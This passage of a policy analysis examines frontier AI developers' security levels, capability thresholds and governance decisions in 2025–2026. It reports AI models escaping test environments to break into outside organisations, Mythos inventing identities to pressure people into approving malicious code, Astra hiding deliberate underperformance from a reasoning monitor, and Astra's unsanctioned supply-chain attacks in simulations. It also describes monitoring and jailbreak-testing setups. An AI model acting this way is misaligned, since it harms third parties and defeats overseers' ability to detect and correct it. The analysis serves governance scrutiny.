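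SL4 may be too low for automated research. RAND defines SL4 as stopping most standard state operations, but states would probably make more than a standard effort to steal a model that could replace a company's researchers. Anthropic recommends that the safety argument hold even against top-tier states, which sounds more like SL5. The company allows for a higher or lower level, depending on which attackers remain outside a credible safety agreement. States and companies inside such an agreement would not need to be treated as threats to one another's weights.

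OpenAI's commitments are harder to compare. IFP complained in 2025 that the company promised no specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading developers are at roughly SL3. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force placed most of them between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that nobody states this publicly. If these outside estimates are right, the leading developers can stop many criminals but not a serious attempt by a state.

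### Known thefts and leaks

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of closed model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The incidents from 2026 described below exposed a model or information about it, but there is no public sign that anyone copied the weights.

Weights have also leaked through people who already had a copy. In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA, which the company had shared with selected researchers, appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak of one of its models. RAND counts these as one clear case, and arguably two, in which the world irreversibly gained access to one of the most capable models of its time. Stronger security on the developers' own servers would not have prevented either leak.

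Hackers and careless staff have exposed other secrets:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology.
- Shortly before 7 April 2026, Anthropic accidentally published draft material about its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* explains that its publishing system made files public unless someone changed the setting.
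- On 7 April, the day Anthropic launched Mythos Preview for selected organisations, outsiders reportedly reached the model itself through access that the company had given a contractor.

The contractor incident gave outsiders access to the model, which Anthropic could end by closing the account. But Anthropic still lost control of a model it had restricted because of its hacking ability, and the outsiders got in through a supplier, one of the routes on RAND's list.

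The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The victim may not notice a theft, and a state that has stolen weights has good reason to keep it secret.

As an invented example, suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that the public would hear about one such theft in ten. Hearing nothing should then lower your estimate only to about 28%. If you also start at 30% for theft by criminals, but expect to hear about eight cases in ten because criminals demand ransoms or publish what they take, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 8%. The lack of public reports is therefore reassuring mainly about thieves who would spread the weights widely.

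### Techniques and distillation

A competitor can get part of a model's value without its weights, for example by stealing the methods behind it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Describing such a method may take only a few sentences, so an employee can reveal it in a conversation or a conference talk, which limits on outgoing data can't prevent. They recommend dividing knowledge so that few people know the whole recipe. This slows research because colleagues can no longer discuss their work freely.

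Distillation is even harder to prevent because the copier uses a strong model as an ordinary customer would, by asking it questions. The copier collects many answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. If the answers show the strong model's reasoning, the other model can learn to imitate that too.

In an advisory of 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

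That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. A limit on each account would catch little, so the developer has to find accounts that work together. If each answer ran to 1,000 words, the collection would total about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the model in the earlier example. All of it would have left the developer's network as legitimate traffic. Rinberg and colleagues' check would not flag the answers either, because the model did write them.

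Distillation is only a partial substitute for theft. It copies how a model responds to the kinds of questions the copier asks, and Brown and colleagues note that the resulting models usually perform much worse than the original. The copier also needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it. The service's filters should block detailed answers about weapons, which makes the most dangerous knowledge harder to collect. But they can't block ordinary programming and reasoning without ruining the product, and those skills are useful for hacking and AI research. The copier, not the original developer, decides whether the new model learns to refuse any requests.

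A developer can hide the model's reasoning, verify customers and ban suspicious groups of accounts, but only refusing to sell access protects the model completely. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the things SL5 must protect, and outputs are easier to protect when the model has no outside customers.

### Whether AI that finds software flaws helps thieves

RAND's scale is based on the assumption that only states have a large supply of unknown software flaws. AI models that find such flaws cheaply weaken this assumption. A criminal group with a good enough model could attack like one of RAND's SL4 adversaries, which would make a developer at SL3 less safe even if its defenses stayed the same.

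Defenders can use the same models. AI developers are unusually well placed to do so because they have the source code of their own systems and can run their newest model on it before outsiders can use that model. They can then repair the flaws they find, which prevents any attacker from exploiting them.

However, defenders must also fix the flaws they find. IFP argues that attackers can use a new tool immediately, while defenders have to test and approve each change before installing it. RAND's examples support this, including the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's own computer. A fix had been available for more than two years, but the employee hadn't installed it, so AI that found more flaws would not have helped.

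In the near term, AI therefore probably helps thieves more than defenders at a large company with thousands of laptops, suppliers and outside programs. Defenders are better placed on the few systems that hold the weights, if the developer has kept the software on them small enough to check completely. Some defences hardly depend on perfect software. A hardware limit on outgoing data still works when the server behind it has a flaw. If a thief needs a second person's approval, an AI model that finds bugs does little to help bribe that person.

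## What developers did when models reached thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all had to decide what to do with a model at or near one of their capability thresholds. Some of these decisions followed from the company's written policy, but others depended more on the company's own judgement or its reaction to an accident.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its first model with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people who have basic training make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for previous models, because of results like those of the uplift trial described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched the same day, gave people less help in that trial and stayed at ASL-2.

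The safeguards were the weapons classifiers, account monitoring and security controls already described. Anthropic did not announce any delay to training or release. It described the step as precautionary and provisional, and said that acting early would let it improve the protections through experience.

The written policy did require the decision in this case, because it had placed the burden of proof on Anthropic since 2024. This is the clearest case of an if-then commitment working as its inventors intended, with safeguards in place before anyone had proof of danger.

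Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Without that change, it would have had to guard against more insiders or delay the model. Anthropic's reasons may be sound, but they would have been more convincing six months earlier, when no launch depended on the change.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

The evidence about Claude Mythos Preview concerned hacking. AISI ran it ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did three times, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Mythos was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, but considers the latest models' abilities in line with the existing trend. AISI's simulated company was small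 and weakly defended, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended network such as a bank's.

Anthropic's main safeguard for Mythos Preview was to limit who could use it. On 7 April 2026, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public briefly lost access when the US government restricted Fable 5, which Anthropic redeployed on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

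Anthropic's most restrictive launch was at its own discretion, since its policy has no capability threshold for hacking. The closest thing to a commitment was a line in the 2025 policy about considering tiered access.

Anthropic kept the April model off the market without ever having stated what level of hacking ability called for restricted access. This is evidence for the company's good judgement and against the idea that thresholds make developers careful. But without a stated level, nobody outside the company could tell in June whether the new safeguards met the standard applied in April.

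### The test incidents of 2026

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and another was a more capable, unreleased model.

Other developers then disclosed their own incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic checked its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, in one case as early as April. A news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) adds that a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the test. In AISI's incident, Mythos invented online identities to press people into approving malicious code.

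None of these incidents involved a malicious customer or stolen weights. They happened during testing, which frontier safety policies covered poorly. Under those policies, developers respond to test results, but here the tests themselves put outsiders at risk.

Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. According to the technology newsletter The SGNL (2026), Hugging Face's security staff noticed the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model. Some outside safety researchers thought the episode might already have met OpenAI's Critical threshold, and when The SGNL wrote about it in August, OpenAI had not said whether it had. If it had, the company was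 developing a Critical model without the safeguards that its framework requires at that stage.

### Astra: the evidence

Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, was not involved in the incident. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, and on 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold.

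OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this. In one of them, ExploitBench, the model has to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got full marks, but OpenAI suspected that it had learned some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

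OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less text. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most direct evidence came from long laboratory tests in which Astra attacked real products. OpenAI's experts gave it a goal, the source code and some standard tools, then supervised it only for safety, without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

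Outside testers were less sure that Astra could beat the best defences. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

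One of the two routes to Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system, but Irregular's results on the toughest targets were evidence against Astra meeting this requirement. OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once, so its testers may have tried harder than Irregular's. Two products are not obviously "many", and the designation depended on expert judgement as well as on the scores. Given the harm that could follow from rating the model too low, erring towards the higher rating was reasonable.

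Later results strengthen the case for that rating. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This resembles the other route to Critical, in which a model is given a general goal and plans and carries out a whole attack on a hardened target.

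GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Because the runs were independent, the model's true success rate on the test network is probably at least 78% (one-sided 95% limit). That estimate applies only to this network under the test conditions. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

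OpenAI rated Astra lower in its other two areas. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry because Astra's scores exceeded the company's warning marks on three of four tests. It judged Astra to be below Critical because the model's scores did not exceed the marks on any of four newer tests of biological design. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI rated Astra below High. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs that had each taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, which was under the company's mark for High.

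### Astra: the safeguards

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists three pre-release measures: encryption of the saved copies of the weights, stricter isolation of the systems that run the model, and an alignment test that could block staff from using the model. A version that passed the test went through a period of restricted use before more employees could use it as a coding assistant.

Monitoring was the most expensive addition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers read the monitored model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the monitored model's reasoning and actions. If the larger models find that it has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff from three teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes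 that it was a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work.

The monitoring overhead of roughly 20% mentioned earlier is a share of the compute OpenAI uses for the inference it monitors, so it is less than a fifth of the company's total compute. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. If 30 of 100 chips were doing monitored inference, monitoring would need about six more.

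Since the alarm can take 30 minutes to reach staff, a response could take an hour. That would have been fast enough to interrupt even the fastest of the UK institute's runs if the monitor noticed the attack early, but a shorter attack might be over by then.

OpenAI relied partly on better refusals to guard against malicious customers. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because attacking models had written the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI had trained Astra against some of the same attackers. To check that Astra could also refuse prompts from unfamiliar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. The test did not include the filters that surround the released model.

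OpenAI spent at least 200,000 chip-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies also searched and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

OpenAI also withholds much of Astra's hacking ability from the public version. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced functions. A programme called Daybreak Blue then opened some of them to vetted defenders. On tasks that required writing a trial attack to prove a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI accepted that the restrictions would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

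The weakest part of the arrangement is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly. This matters for the thresholds because Astra's rating in AI self-improvement depends on a score that was too low to reach the threshold. However, OpenAI had instructed Astra to deceive in this experiment, and it does not report that Astra held back on its capability tests.

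Outside evidence about the model's own behaviour is mixed. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of the test in which it never attacked the tempting targets that GPT-5.6 Sol often did. On 28 September AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had already added a caution to its system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere.

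### Whether the threshold stopped Astra's training

OpenAI held back several different things in July and August, for different reasons.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Internal work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules | From 7 August; a significant amount was still on hold on 18 August | The possible Critical rating |
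| A large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | The incident, and higher standards for the safety of training |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | The same |
| Astra's release | Until 3 September | The possible Critical rating |

The best-known of these measures, the two-week pause, had little to do with the threshold. In its August statement, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of both the incident and the early results on Astra. In September, it wrote more specifically that the pause followed the incident and was meant to harden the systems used for training. The pause covered recent models generally, not only the one that might be Critical.

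The threshold more plausibly explains the restrictions of 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI stopped work that did not meet the new rules and began monitoring every use of Astra with software tools. It released the model 27 days after that announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

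But the framework left those safeguards almost entirely undefined. At the Critical level, it called for a halt until OpenAI had specified suitable ones. OpenAI therefore wrote the requirements during the same weeks it was deciding whether its work met them, and it borrowed many of them from its response to the incident. OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it publicly confirmed the Critical rating. This may not have broken the rule, because the company had been treating Astra as possibly Critical for three weeks and said the new requirements were in place. But it published only a description of its controls, with no standard for judging whether they were sufficient, so outsiders could not check whether the run had restarted too early.

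Without the threshold, OpenAI would probably still have paused training after the incident and expanded its monitoring. But it might not have stopped the non-compliant work on Astra, which had not misbehaved, and it would have had less reason to delay the release. The threshold would still have applied on 7 August if the incident had not happened, but OpenAI would have had to define a safe training environment from scratch and might have set weaker requirements for it.

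OpenAI had also restricted a model that summer, though no threshold prompted it to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which a limited number of staff were using. The model failed in ways that the tests before internal use had not covered. OpenAI cut off access, built new tests and closer monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited use.

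Competitors did not slow down with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Anthropic's own models had recently broken into three organisations, which casts doubt on that claim. Axios also observed that neither company was stopping.

OpenAI has since moved towards controls that apply whether or not a model has been found to reach a capability threshold. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats a full safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, as a distant goal. By November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, and EconoTimes reports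 that it concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Controls of this kind would have covered the July tests, which the Critical threshold did not cover.

### Gemini models that set off Google's alerts

According to Google's published findings from 2025, three Gemini models came close enough to a Critical Capability Level to set off an alert, but Google did not conclude that any of them had reached it.

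Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks in the first half of the year. Google thought a revised version might reach the CCL within months, so it planned more frequent tests and brought forward its work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios. Google released it with extra safeguards as a precaution. Gemini 3 Pro set off the cyber alert again in November.

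Google announced no pause in training and no delayed release for any of these models. Its written policy did shape its response, since the alerts are meant to give the company time to prepare. The alerts also let Google respond less strictly to uncertainty than its rivals did. When Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, they applied the safeguards for a model that had. A Gemini model in a similar position could remain officially below its CCL while Google prepared, and readers had to trust Google's judgment of how far below it was. These findings predate Google's Tracked Capability Levels.

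### Gates on training, internal use and release

Most of the restrictions in these cases applied to release, one of the three stages into which OpenAI now sorts its safeguards. Only OpenAI publicly reported holding back training, and it first held back training because of an incident.

| Model | Gate on training | Gate on internal use | Gate on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | No pause announced | No pause announced | ASL-3 safeguards in place at launch, as the policy required |
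| Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 (April to June 2026) | No hacking threshold | No hacking threshold | Selected organisations first, then a public model with safeguards, at Anthropic's discretion |
| OpenAI's model for long tasks (July 2026) | No pause announced | Access cut off after unexpected failures, then partly restored | No threshold involved |
| GPT-6 Astra (July to September 2026) | Two-week pause after the incident; large run held until 28 August | Non-compliant work stopped under the framework; alignment test before staff could use the model | Delayed until 3 September under the framework; advanced hacking functions limited to vetted users |
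| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think and 3 Pro (2025) | No pause announced | No pause announced | Released after alerts; extra weapons safeguards for Deep Think |

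## Who decides, and when a developer may proceed without the safeguards

Someone has to weigh the evidence and decide whether a test result should stop a model's training or release. At Anthropic and OpenAI, that person is normally the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

### From the assessment to the decision

Anthropic publishes its main document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its specialists write the report, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. Trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and the internal criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether training or release may go ahead.

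They approve the report before sending it, with their decision, to Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust to elect some of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must both approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

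The officer also approves individual training and release decisions, reviews major contracts, receives reports of violations and decides what unclear wording in the policy means. That is a lot of power for one employee, so as a check, staff can report suspected violations anonymously to an executive who does not work under the officer, or to a board member if the report concerns the officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, but until July 2026 everyone with regular clearance did.

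Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it can release a model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model during that time.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, reviews both and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a chosen delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides which remaining risks to take. A board committee can ask for information and review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's board therefore has a clearer power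 to overrule decisions than Anthropic's board has under Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI's board has to notice a bad decision and choose to intervene.

Google has been less specific. The February 2025 version of its framework said that "appropriate" governance bodies would decide on the plan for a model that had set off an alert. It gave three examples: the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. It did not say which of them would make the final decision, or what would happen if they disagreed.

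### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that this commitment always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for imminent catastrophe that only AI could help to stop. The second version, from 2024, greatly widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also have to press the US government to act.

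Version 3.0 removed the promise. Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests rarely gave a clear answer. By the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had moved slowly, and the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable states, looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

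Another reason, from Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if crossing it meant very costly safeguards or a pause. Removing these consequences makes it easier to report the danger accurately, but it also means that Anthropic need not act on an accurate report.

### What replaced it

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections but turned its higher standards into recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced its old promise with duties to publish more about its risks and plans, and with some narrower promises to delay.

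In each Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate how much danger remains after its safeguards, say whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It must also acknowledge significant risks from its own models even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. So Anthropic could report that the risk is high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause nearly as much alarm as a pause.

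Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated goals on which the company grades itself. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its paid public programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only "moderate confidence" of doing this by 1 January 2027, and finished on 6 October 2026. This is a real result, though Anthropic chose the goal and wrote and marked the test. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one merely because it cannot meet it.

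The promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing. They mostly apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
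| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't cover the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic has two close competitors, one careful and one careless. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and one of its competitors is careless. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about other companies to tell which situation it is in.

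A developer is unlikely to have a clear lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had already declared its research threshold met, so these promises no longer concern a distant future.

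Anthropic remains free to pause when nothing obliges it to, a point Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 after readers found the wording unclear.

### OpenAI's and Google's clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework still has a clause much like Anthropic's old exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

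Requiring OpenAI to stay more careful than a competitor is a weak condition if the competitor does almost nothing. If OpenAI's filters stop 95% of malicious requests and the competitor's stop 40%, OpenAI could go down to 50% and still be the more careful of the two. Whether it may do so depends entirely on whether it judges that the overall risk would hardly rise.

Google said in 2025 that its safeguards were recommendations for the industry as a whole and would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones. It added that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did so. Unlike OpenAI, it set no conditions for using this exception.

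OpenAI begins with strong requirements and may lower them if a competitor is careless. Anthropic, as Williams and Freund describe the change, now begins with weaker requirements and promises to raise them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The result could be the same when a careless competitor appears, but OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its requirements, whereas Anthropic would not have to change its own.

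### The collective-action argument

All three companies rely on the idea that one developer's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. The table below gives a simple example with invented numbers. Developers A and B each have a dangerous model whose safeguards are not ready, and each can wait or proceed. Higher numbers are better for the developer, and A's result comes first.

| | B waits | B proceeds |
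|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by proceeding, and the same is true for B. Both therefore proceed and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to wait no matter what, it risks ending up with 0. Promising to wait only if B does is safer, but A then needs a way to check whether B is waiting.

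This explains why a company would want to proceed, but it does not show that proceeding is good for anyone else. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

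Whether that is right depends on how much A's pause changes B's behaviour. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if both proceed, with 3 percentage points coming from A and 7 from B. If A stops, the world becomes less safe only if B's share rises above 10 points, an increase of more than 43%. If A and B had contributed 5 points each, B's share would have to double. If A had contributed 1 point and B 9, an increase of 11% would be enough. The argument is therefore strongest for a developer that is much more careful than its competitors.

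B's share could rise because A's researchers and customers move to B, or because B loses the benefit of A's safety work. It could also fall because B has less reason to hurry with A out of the race. Williams and Freund also think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have pushed others to tackle the problem together. Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of either effect.

The length of the pause matters too. A company that stopped for two years might well lose its researchers and its influence, but one that stopped for a month would keep nearly all of both. When OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, competitors did not slow down, which supports Anthropic's claim that they wouldn't. But OpenAI still released Astra within a month of restricting work on it, so the pause did not stop the company from competing. Anthropic's argument is a good one against promising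 to stop for as long as it takes, but it is much weaker against promising to accept delays of a few weeks or months.

Every developer can also use this argument. Each may believe that it is more careful than the rest and that the world needs it in the lead. If they all act on this belief, none will wait for the safeguards, even though they cannot all be right.

### Who judges marginal risk

The companies' exceptions depend on marginal risk, which is a sensible measure for some kinds of misuse. A terrorist needs only one model that will help make a weapon, so if such a model is already on sale without safeguards, a second one may add little risk.

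The marginal-risk argument works badly for accidents. If two developers each have an independent 2% chance of catastrophically losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. The second developer almost doubles the risk, so its competitor's recklessness does not excuse it. Yet OpenAI's clause covers all three of the company's tracked areas, including AI self-improvement, where such accidents are a large part of the concern. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk does not distinguish between misuse and accidents either.

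The developer that wants to proceed makes the initial estimate of its added risk. It knows its own model well but can only guess what unreleased models its competitors have and how well they guard them. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept its old promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to call its added risk small even when it was not.

Version 3.4 partly addresses this. When Anthropic believes that the risk from the whole industry is high and uses marginal risk to justify proceeding, it must describe its competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. The board and the Trust must also approve, so the judgement goes before people who did not write the report. But their approval is required only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision,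 and the policy does not specify who decides whether it does. Questions of interpretation go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough.

### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

Critics mainly object that Anthropic gave up a commitment device, a promise a company makes while stopping is easy so that it will be hard to back out later, when stopping has become difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to release and will go ahead whenever its own arguments seem reasonable to it. Mowshowitz credits the company for saying so openly instead of silently breaking the promise, but asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

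Anthropic's own account of the first policy supports the critics on one point. The company says that having to meet the ASL-3 standard drove it to develop better classifiers, so a binding requirement did change its behaviour, at least when meeting it was manageable. Anthropic hopes that the Roadmap will exert similar pressure, but missing a public goal would embarrass the company rather than stop a launch, as missing a requirement was supposed to do.

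A separate complaint is about trust. Williams and Freund report that many people had thought the pause commitment was binding despite the exception, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of these people now doubt the new commitments too.

On 18 November 2026, before Anthropic's stock-market listing, critics published a joint statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its dropped commitment to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and people who want AI development to go faster. The range of signers suggests that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they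 probably disagree about what it should do instead.

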